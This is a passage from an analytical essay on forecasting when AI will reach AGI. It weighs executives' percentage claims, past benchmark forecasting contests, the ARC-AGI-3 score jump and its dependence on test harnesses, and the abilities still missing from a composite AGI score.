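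If the robot notices each failure and can try that insertion once more, it finishes about 80% of the bookcases, even if its hands get no better. DeepMind's system does correct itself when a step fails. Retries are therefore an easy way to gain a nine of reliability when mistakes are visible and harmless. They don't help once a car has hit someone, which is why self-driving is such a good example for Karpathy's argument. He extends the argument to software that handles people's private data, where a leak can't be undone either.

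Some recent jumps don't fit the march of nines. Before o1, no model had answered more than two of Thompson's five hardest test questions correctly, and Thompson expected them to stay difficult for a long time. Then o1 got all five right. On ARC-AGI-3, the software that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning cut the gap between the model's score and 100% from 37.3 percentage points to 0.1, according to AGI Society's figures. That is a gain of about two and a half nines in one step.

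The difference probably comes from what causes the failures. If most of them share one cause, such as a model forgetting its own reasoning, fixing that cause removes them together. A self-driving car fails for thousands of unrelated reasons, from a mattress on the motorway to a police officer waving traffic through a red light, which engineers have to deal with more or less one at a time. Made-up facts seem closer to the self-driving case. On PersonQA, a test designed to provoke them, Thompson lists a rate of 30% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and 13% for its deep research agent of February 2025, an improvement of about a third of a nine in nine months.

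A forecaster looking at a score of 90% would therefore want to know whether the remaining failures have anything in common. The score doesn't show this, and one system at 90% could reach 99.9% in a month while another takes a decade.

### OpenAI's 80%

Thompson at least gives a reason for every point, while OpenAI's executives have offered percentages with much less justification. Greg Brockman said 70–80% in April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk's Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026) reported that he testified in early May in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Lopatto, who covered the trial for *The Verge*, noted his figure on the stand as 80%. In late August, Heath's *TIME* profile reported that Mark Chen also said 80%.

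爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a summary of the profile, reports that Heath spent two weeks at OpenAI's headquarters, interviewed more than 20 people and talked to Altman for over two hours. Altman admitted that the company had fallen behind where it wanted to be in both its products and pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He still expected OpenAI to declare by December 2026 that it had achieved AGI internally, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026).

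Extrapolating an arrival date from OpenAI's 80% with a straight line requires two points. Brockman's figure from May and Chen's from August are the same, so a line through them is flat and never reaches 100%. The alternative is to use the date when progress was at 0% as the other point, but nobody at OpenAI has said when that was.

| If the journey began with | Time to cover 80% | Line reaches 100% |
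|---|---|---|
| The 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI became a field | 70 years | Early 2044 |
| The founding of OpenAI, December 2015 | 10.7 years | Spring 2029 |
| GPT-3, mid-2020 | 6.2 years | Early 2028 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 3.7 years | August 2027 |

None of these gives Altman's date. To cover the last 20 points in the four months from late August to the end of December, OpenAI would have to gain five points a month. At that pace, it would have started from zero in April 2025, when it was already selling o3. Altman and Chen can both be right if progress is speeding up sharply, as Brockman believes, or if Chen meant a share of the work rather than the time. They may also have meant different things by AGI.

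In July 2024, OpenAI showed employees a five-level scale of AI and placed itself just short of the second level, "Reasoners", meaning systems that solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate. Fortune (2024) said it was unclear whether AGI fell at level 4, where AI helps to make inventions, or somewhere beyond level 5. No report connects Chen's 80% with this scale, although four levels out of five is also 80%. Even if they were connected, nothing suggests that the levels are equally far apart.

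Brockman's explanation in court was more informative than the 80% figure. He said the models were smart and capable but "not fully connected to the world" (quoted in techyes' *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*), and that society was still working out how to integrate them. So for Brockman, the remaining 20% was largely a matter of what the models could access and how people used them.

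OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Brockman called it a "generational leap", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). 卜's *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型* summarises an interview with the newsletter *Stratechery* in which Brockman described two years when engineers had to write a special connector for every program an AI was to use. Astra can operate almost any software through the screen, as a person does. If most of what was missing was a connection to the world, this ability would supply a good part of it.

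In the same interview, Brockman said that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. Speaking for himself, he said, "I do think we're there." Taken literally, that means one executive put OpenAI at 80% and another put it at 100% within about two weeks. An outsider who had carefully extrapolated from the 80% would have learned nothing about when the company would start to speak of an AGI era.

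The 80% figure indicates that two senior people who can see unreleased models think we are closer to AGI than to the starting point. Their view carries some weight because they know more than any outsider, and Brockman gave his figure under oath. But the figure narrows the range of arrival dates very little, since dates from 2026 to 2044 all fit.

### Declarations of arrival

OpenAI's Altman and Brockman have both softened their claims about AGI when pressed. techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes a *Forbes* profile in which Altman said "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. Siegler notes that Brockman, asked in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, also called the term a "mission concept or spiritual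 concept".

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026, "I think we've achieved AGI." On an earnings call in August, according to 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), he limited the claim to many tasks and said the industry hadn't agreed on what intelligence is or how to measure AGI. He pointed instead to a perfect score by Nvidia's agent software on ARC-AGI-3. François Chollet, the test's creator, replied within hours that Nvidia had used the public demonstration set, which isn't the benchmark. In September, after Astra came out, Huang said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society observes that neither he nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

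Huang and Altman both have a commercial interest in these claims. Nvidia supplies the chips, and 新智元, which expects OpenAI to go public in 2027, argues that Altman needs to be able to claim AGI before then. These interests are a reason to discount the timing of the claims, but they don't make the claims false. People with less at stake have said the same. Mark Gubrud, who says he invented the term AGI, declared it achieved in March, the day before Huang did.

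Another reason such declarations are a poor guide to dates is that experts have been making them for six years. According to Thompson's log, Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the research group EleutherAI, called GPT-3 AGI when the countdown stood at 30%, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google wrote that AGI was "already here" when it stood at 55%. Gubrud and Huang made their declarations at 97%.

OpenAI's dated goals are easier for outsiders to check than its 80%. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that in October 2025 the company said it would build an AI research intern in 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and that it would rather define the latter than look for a definition of AGI that satisfied everyone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, now describes Astra as the intern, which he had planned for September 2026. 爱范儿 mentions a demonstration of automated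 research in which the system could do a week of a junior AI researcher's work. OpenAI was again assessing its own progress, and meeting one deadline doesn't guarantee that it will meet the next. But another laboratory could give Astra a week's worth of junior research and grade the result, while nobody outside OpenAI can test the missing 20% that way.

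## Benchmarks whose later scores are known: MATH and ARC-AGI

Outsiders can check a forecast of a benchmark score, unlike an executive's estimate that AI is 80% of the way to AGI. Anyone can extrapolate from the scores available on some past date and compare the result with later scores. Benchmarks don't measure the distance to AGI, but their scores are also percentages with a minimum and a maximum, and on several benchmarks AI has gone from near the bottom to near the top within a few years.

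### The 2021 contest

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. About 60 to 70 people predicted the best AI score on four benchmarks for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave probabilities across the range of possible scores, and each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. The benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition maths problems with free-form answers; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam; a test of video recognition; and a test of recognising images altered to fool the model.

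Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the first results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had given a 90% chance of containing them. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the forecasters expected it to reach 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The best score reached about 52% three years early.

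Almost all of that miss came from one paper. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and the result was published on the day the forecasts closed. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

Steinhardt considered several excuses for the forecasters. The average payout was only about $80 per benchmark, Hypermind's interface limited how uncertain a forecast could be, and the participants may not have been very good. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety worked without the interface's limits and still gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026. Steinhardt had expected lower scores than the contest's forecasters did, and suspected that the typical machine learning researcher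 would have done worse still. When MATH first came out, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

A straight line would also have missed, but in the other direction. A line drawn in June 2022 through 6.9% and 50.3% reaches 100% around July 2023, but the best score on 30 June 2023 was 69.6%, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). A new line through 50.3% and 69.6% reaches 100% in January 2025. That was about right, since by 2025 models were scoring above 97% on a 500-question subset of the test. I doubt anyone could have told from the scores that the second line would be much more accurate than the first.

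For the second year Steinhardt entered personal forecasts, with written reasons. They did well. The MATH result came at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Instead of only extending the trend, Steinhardt had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH and estimated how many points each might add. Most of them happened. The list left out the fact that larger models usually train on more data as well, and the possibility that the next record-holder would be worse than Minerva in some respects. (It had trained on far less mathematical text.)

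The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well as Steinhardt, while Hypermind's crowd again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. In a separate tournament, "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general questions, at first gave only a 5% chance that the top MATH score would be above 55% in 2024, although Minerva had already reached 50% or was about to.

The score also depended on whether systems could use tools. The 69.6% counts only systems without a calculator. Within weeks, GPT-4 with a tool for running code scored 84.3%, as a reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out.

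### Have forecasters improved?

In a larger survey, 421 people, most with some professional or academic experience in AI, predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
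| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The largest miss was 20 points, compared with 38 on MATH in 2022. Many respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and on these four tests 70 to 87% of the ranges did contain it. These ranges were well calibrated, much better than those in the 2021 contest.

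It's less clear that the forecasters had become more skilful. The people and tests were different, and three of the four scores were already well above the floor. FrontierMath was the exception, but its near-perfect median combined two opposite errors. OpenAI's o3 raised the record from 2% to about 24% while the survey was open. Epoch AI notes that the median forecast made before o3 was around 30% too low, and the median made afterwards was around 10% too high.

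Knowing that a score follows an S-curve doesn't tell forecasters where it will level off. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents reasoned that the score was on the steep part of the curve and so should soon be near the top, which they put at about 90%. It stopped at 80.9%. Epoch AI found this slightly puzzling, because only 5 to 10% of the questions seem to be faulty and models had collectively solved 87% of them.

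The same respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. People can therefore forecast test scores quite well and still be very wrong about the consequences. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* reviews predictions its author made in January. By early March, the prediction about the length of software tasks AI could complete already seemed clearly too low.

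### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 100% in eight months

François Chollet began the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests in 2019. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, launched the third version on 25 March 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, presses keys or clicks on cells, and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private and uses 55 of those to score commercial models.

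The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the scoring. If the median person who completed a level needed h actions and the AI needed a, the level score is

(h / a)²,

with a cap slightly above 1. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%, at which point the testers stop the run. Within a game the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. The total is the average over all the games.

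The table lists the official scores from spring to September, all obtained without special software from the model's developer. Each forecast uses only the score in its row and the one above. The last column uses the same two scores but extrapolates on the logit scale to 95%.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Straight line reaches 100% | Logit line reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | – | – |
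| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 2070 | June 2027 |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 2034 | November 2026 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | January 2028 | November 2026 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | September 2026 | August 2026 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | October 2026 | November 2026 |

On 1 May, a straight-line extrapolation implied that models would take another 44 years to reach 100% on the test. Four months later, Astra scored above 60%, and 99.9% when run with OpenAI's own software. By 17 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% and models from Google and Anthropic above 97%.

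Even the 44-year estimate is sensitive to small changes in the scores. The score first reported for GPT-5.4 was 0.26%, and extrapolating from it gives 59 years. The foundation also changed the scoring in April, between the two models. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that each level had been scored against the second-best human player, which let one lucky run set the standard, and was then scored against the median player. The foundation estimated the effect at about half a percentage point, which is more than GPT-5.5's entire score.

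Someone who had followed the best score instead of OpenAI's models would have had no arrival date, because the scores fell. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had 0.50% at the launch, and on 1 May its successor, Opus 4.7, had 0.18%, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports.

The logit line did much better. From June onwards, its forecast dates stayed within three months of each other, while those from the straight line moved by more than seven years. The logit suits ARC-AGI-3 better than it suits the AGI Score, because ARC-AGI-3's many games test roughly one ability. I wouldn't give this success too much weight. The May forecast depends on a difference of a quarter of a percentage point, and starting from 0.26% moves it to January 2028. On MATH, a logit line drawn in June 2022 gives about 95% for June 2023, which is hardly closer to the actual 69.6% than the straight line's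 forecast.

### What each harness allowed

A harness is the software that supplies a model's memory, tools and instructions during a test. At the launch, ARC Prize kept the harness as small as possible. The model had no tools, only a three-line prompt telling it to win the game, and it could carry its own written reply forward to the next turn.

The foundation had good reason to be strict, because people can put a lot of their own intelligence into a harness, and a score that rises for that reason is little evidence of the model's ability. It had paid researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tested those harnesses on other games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another.

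OpenAI objected to the minimal setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Bigio and Sanders looked through GPT-5.6 Sol's games and found that the software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind the moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves.

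Changing two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. One setting kept the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, replaced older material with a summary instead of deleting it. OpenAI's products already use both.

Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that a developer builds for the test or that contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer. ARC Prize now reports results under two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds the developer's own methods for managing a long conversation, including keeping hidden reasoning.

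ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores under both, for different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the adapter, which was also cheaper than the Standard harness. Constantin (2026) points out in the Next Web article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

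Constantin also found that many reports had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different tests. The mistake is easy to make because ARC Prize's own results table puts both figures in one column without naming the harness. Without the adapter, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. With it, the rise might have been from about 22% to 99.9%, if GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the private games would have tripled as it did on the public ones. Progress was very fast either way, but a forecaster who mixed the two tests would have counted 37 points gained from the software on top of the 55 gained from the model.

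### Why the score sat near zero and then jumped

In Rasch's model, if p is the share of questions a system gets right, a small gain in ability raises p at a rate of

p(1 − p).

This rate is 0.25 at a score of 50% and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%, so the same gain adds about 25 times as many points in the middle of the scale as near either end. The ARC-AGI series illustrates this, since GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra were both tested on all three versions.

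| Test | GPT-5.6, July 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97.5% | 98.5% | 1.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 2.5 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% | 54.9 |

One pair of models gives gains of 1 point or 55, depending on the test.

When scores are near zero, a model can learn a good deal without scoring. ARC Prize reviewed replays from the spring and found that Opus 4.7 often identified what a control did but couldn't use this to work out how the whole game worked. In one game it had learned by its fourth action how to rotate a container and by its sixth that another control poured paint. It never combined them to copy the target picture, and it scored 0%.

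The weighting of the levels hides progress too. Opus 4.7 took 136 actions to finish the first level of a game called ar25, while Opus 4.8 took 24, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). But ar25 has eight levels, and the first counts for only 1/36 of the game's score, so even a perfect first level adds less than 3 points.

The squared formula then makes the middle of the score curve steeper. An AI that completes every level, starts with four times as many actions as a person, and halves that number with each new version would score 6%, then 25%, then 100%. A straight line through the first two scores would reach 100% after four more versions, but the AI would need only one.

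The foundation had expected AI to solve the games inefficiently at first and become efficient later. Instead, once a leading model had inferred how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as people do. Astra, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* similarly reports that Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level.

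A switch of this kind should leave few models with middling scores, and ARC Prize's table has few. Of the 19 entries since July with an ARC-AGI-3 score, ten are below 11%, six are above 96%, and three are in between. The mixture of harnesses probably exaggerates the split. But Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, from November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so a model can still do very well on one and score near zero on the other.

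Scores on mathematics tests may jump for a related reason. A commenter on Steinhardt's first post suggested that once a model can do elementary algebra reliably, many problems become solvable at once. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, achieved by Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this score to 98% and calls the test saturated.

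ARC-AGI-1 scores stop rising near the top of the scale. Ten models in ARC Prize's table have exactly 98.5%, from Anthropic's Fable 5 in June to GPT-6.2 in November. These identical scores don't show that AI made no progress in those five months. The practical ceiling may also be below 100%, since *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who took the private version scored 97% and 98%.

### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

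ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 means only that the AI completed every level of the benchmark's games at least as efficiently as the median person who completed that level. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation says they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It warned at launch that a full score wouldn't prove AGI. Mike Knoop, its other co-founder, wrote after Astra's result that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet" (quoted by The Next Web).

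The foundation may always find something else to test. It says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI, and it describes that gap as a moving target that calls for new versions as AI improves. Its next tests may cover open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. In a series like this, scores on each version will start low and end high however close AGI is, so scores on the latest version are a poor basis for extrapolating to AGI.

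A score of 100% is also an odd measure of human level. The foundation says that humans can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. On the public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48%. By that standard, GPT-5.6 Sol was already approaching an ordinary person in July, with a score of 38.3% under OpenAI's settings and 7.8% in the official table.

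Models can also score high because they were trained on similar puzzles. The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained recent models on large numbers of puzzles resembling those in ARC-AGI-1 and 2. As evidence it cites Google's Gemini 3, which used the tests' number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. ARC-AGI-3's private games are deliberately different from its public ones, which makes it harder, but not impossible, to raise scores through such training.

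### What carries over to a composite score

The AGI Score adds up many tests, so it can climb steadily even if every part of it rises suddenly. Suppose each of ten domains goes from 0 to 10 points in four months, and each starts rising a year after the one before. The total then gains about 10 points a year for almost a decade, and a straight line through two scores a year apart gives nearly the right date for reaching 100.

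This works only because the take-offs in the example are evenly spaced. If five domains took off in the first two years and the next needed an idea that nobody had yet, the same line would predict a date that was far too early. A forecaster who sees only the total can't distinguish the two cases in advance.

A score can jump even if it averages many parts. ARC-AGI-3 averages results over 55 private games with several levels each, and its score still jumped because all the games require the same few skills. The AGI Score's domains are more varied, so I expect its total to change more smoothly than the ARC-AGI-3 score, but less smoothly than an average of ten unrelated tests.

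The floor effect also applies fully here. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 in May were almost useless for predicting what would happen by September, and a zero for memory storage is even less useful. Forecasters who extrapolate from the flat line in that domain are making the same mistake as the person who used GPT-5.5's score to predict 2070.

The fast progress on MATH and ARC-AGI is a poor guide to other hard problems, because famous benchmarks are a biased sample. Designers choose tasks just beyond current models, and developers then work on them because the scores attract attention. The altered-image test in Steinhardt's contest got less attention, and its scores rose more slowly than the forecasters expected. Memory storage could improve as quickly as MATH and ARC-AGI scores did, or as slowly as scores on the altered-image test.

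## Forecasting the missing abilities one by one

A forecaster who distrusts straight-line extrapolation can list what the latest model can't do and judge how hard each missing ability will be to add. Khoja and Hiscott did this for the AGI Score in October 2025, with substantial input from Hendrycks. Andrej Karpathy had just said that AGI was about a decade away. Khoja and Hiscott expected it much sooner, because only one ability on their list seemed to need a new idea.

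### Three sizes of advance

Khoja and Hiscott sort advances in AI by how much they change. Most are "business as usual", meaning incremental engineering such as training a model on better data. A standard breakthrough is about as big as the one behind OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024. A paradigm shift, such as the pretrained transformer behind today's language models, reshapes the whole field. These categories matter for forecasting dates because breakthroughs can't be scheduled, while incremental engineering goes on all the time.

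They end by listing five abilities that still need work. The table lists their evidence next to the points GPT-5 lost on the AGI Score.

| Ability | Points GPT-5 lacks | Evidence in October 2025 | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | 2 | 70.8% on SPACE (people: 88.9%) | Ordinary engineering |
| World modelling (a feel for how objects behave) | Up to 2 | Barely better than chance on IntPhys 2 | Ordinary engineering |
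| Spatial navigation memory | Up to 3 | 59.7% on MindCube | Ordinary engineering |
| Avoiding made-up facts | 4 | False answers to over 30% of SimpleQA | Ordinary engineering |
| Continual learning (long-term memory storage) | 10 | Nothing kept between sessions | Standard breakthrough |

The case that ordinary engineering will be enough rests mostly on how fast scores have risen recently. In MindCube, a model sees a few views of a real scene and must say where things are or how the scene would look after a move, including parts that no picture shows. People score about 95% on a subset of it, according to Epoch AI. GPT-4o scored 38.8%, and GPT-5 scored 21 points higher 15 months later. On SPACE, the gain over the same period was 27 points. At that pace, models would match people on SPACE in mid-2026 and on MindCube in autumn 2027. Forecasting each ability separately therefore still means extending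 straight lines, but the lines are shorter and run through the middle of the scale, where straight lines work best.

For made-up facts, Khoja and Hiscott have better evidence than a trend, because one company had already solved most of the problem and others can usually follow. Anthropic's Claude models made up answers far less often than OpenAI's did, and came close to the human rate. Voice models from a startup, Sesame AI, were similarly well ahead of those from the largest companies, which suggests that hearing was a neglected problem more than a hard one.

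The case for a forecast is weakest for world modelling. IntPhys 2, a test from Meta, measures whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically plausible. Models scored close to chance, so there was no progress to extrapolate. Yann LeCun, who long headed AI research at Meta, and others argue that the problem may need more fundamental advances. Khoja and Hiscott reply that general progress is "a tide that lifts many boats", which is a reasonable expectation rather than a measured result.

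They also suspect that poor visual perception explains much of what looks like weak reasoning. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, top models did worse than most people when given the puzzles as images, but scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people when given descriptions of the same puzzles. An engineer found that enlarging ARC-AGI puzzles, without changing their logic, made models much worse at them. If perception is the common cause, improving it would raise scores in several domains at once.

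The five abilities account for at most 21 of GPT-5's 43 missing points. A model that mastered all five and improved at nothing else would score 78%. Most of the other 22 points are in speed (7), hearing (4) and reasoning (3), which Khoja and Hiscott also leave to ordinary engineering. They don't discuss the 2 points GPT-5 lost for fluency or the 1 it lost for knowledge of culture.

No ability on the list requires a paradigm shift. Khoja and Hiscott think continual learning needs only a standard breakthrough, partly because AI companies were already working on it and had ideas to try. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested, for example, that a model might update its weights while it worked through a long context.

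### Khoja's forecast

Khoja, speaking only for himself, estimated a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, he said the newest models had made him more confident in the forecast, but he repeated the same two percentages. He probably meant that he was surer of his reasoning, since the percentages should have risen if he had come to expect such a model sooner.

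A 50% chance of success between October 2025 and the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, imply that the yearly chance rises. If it stayed constant, the chance by the end of 2030 would be only 68%. Reaching 80% requires the yearly chance to rise from an average of about 20% before 2029 to about 37% afterwards. This is sensible for a goal with several parts, since success is very unlikely in the first year, when most of the parts are still missing.

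### Why the last ability decides the date

A full score is possible only once the last missing ability arrives, so the forecaster needs the chance that all five gaps have closed by a given year. That can be much lower than the chance that any one of them has closed.

Suppose each gap has an 80% chance of closing by a certain year. If the gaps are independent, so that news about one says nothing about the others, the chance that all five close is

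0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

If the five gaps either all close or all stay open, the chance that they all close is 80%. If they are independent, each needs an 87% chance of closing for an even chance overall, because 0.87⁵ is about 0.5. To reach Khoja's 80% by 2030, each would need a 96% chance.

Most real cases lie in between. For example, there might be a 75% chance that AI research keeps up its pace, in which case each gap closes with probability 95%, and a 25% chance that it slows down, in which case each closes with probability 35%. Each gap still has an 80% chance of closing overall, but the chance that all five close is 58%.

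Independence isn't the worst case either. For n gaps with chances p₁ to pₙ, the chance P that all of them close has these limits:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

| How the five gaps are related | Chance that all five close |
|---|---|
| Exactly one always stays open | 0% |
| Independent | 33% |
| Shared pace of research, as in the example | 58% |
| All close or none does | 80% |

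The 0% is an extreme case, but work on one gap can slow work on another. If a company moves its best engineers from audio to coding, the coding gap becomes more likely to close and the audio gap less likely.

The upper limit is more useful in practice. If continual learning has a 60% chance of arriving by 2028, the chance for the whole list can't exceed 60%, however fast vision improves. So Khoja's forecast is largely about memory. If everything else had a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, independently of memory, an overall chance of 50% would require about a 56% chance for memory.

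### Do the abilities arrive together?

In late 2025, different AI abilities seemed to improve together. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a dashboard that ranks models on text and on vision, with vision tests that cover navigation, mental visualisation and intuitive physics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first in both when it was released, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged second in both. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, which would be of little use if the underlying abilities improved independently.

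Evidence from 2026 is more mixed. In June, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* tested whether vision was keeping up with mathematics and coding. The reasoning was that truly general intelligence might still be far away if new models were dramatically better at mathematics and coding but only slightly better with images. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many of the test problems, while Google's Gemini models could not.

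A company can evidently lead in vision without leading in other abilities. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led two separate image tests. But on the October version of a broad index of office work, coding, science and general knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), Google's best model scored 50 and Anthropic's scored 58.

Such comparisons show how much models differ at one moment, but a forecaster needs to know whether the abilities tend to improve in the same years. Over a year or two, they all depend on the same chips and investors. A funding slump would delay nearly all of them, and AI that speeds up research would bring nearly all of them forward. The four engineering gaps are therefore more likely to close or stay open together than the differences between companies suggest.

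Memory storage is the exception, since a better model with the same fixed weights would still score zero on it. A reasonable compromise is to treat the four engineering gaps as one block and memory as independent of it. If the block and the memory gap each have an 80% chance of closing, the chance that both close is 64%, about twice the chance for five independent gaps at 80% each.

### What became of the five barriers

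When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the AGI Score in October 2025, they named five barriers that made a score of 100% "unlikely in the next year": abstract reasoning as tested by ARC-AGI, world models, spatial navigation memory, made-up facts and continual learning. The year has passed and nobody has published such a score, so the forecast was almost certainly right. But it was an easy forecast to make, because GPT-5 was 43 points short. Progress on each barrier is more informative than the overall result.

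Of the missing abilities, models gained abstract reasoning fastest. ARC Prize scored GPT-5.5 at 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring, and by September GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed the benchmark with its reasoning preserved between moves. An ability can therefore seem entirely missing only a few months before models acquire it.

There is no comparable result for continual learning. In August 2025, Sam Altman hinted that memory would matter for GPT-6, saying that people wanted it. When Astra came out a year later, AGI Society highlighted its results on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, computer use, office automation, programming, professional work, hard academic questions and unfamiliar games. None of them tests whether the model can learn something in one session and use it a week later. The nearest evidence is the gain from preserved reasoning on ARC-AGI-3, but that involves memory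 only within a single game. Altman may also have meant product features that store notes about a user, which earn no credit in the AGI Score.

AI models have only partly solved image understanding. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 89.4% across five tasks, including counting objects and reading text, in *Vision Evals* by Roboflow, a company that sells computer vision tools. The same model led Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, with only 64%. That score is the share of the test's 161 questions that a model answers correctly in all three attempts. Models could run code and inspect the images with software, but they often failed even after a long inspection. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and scored one point higher.

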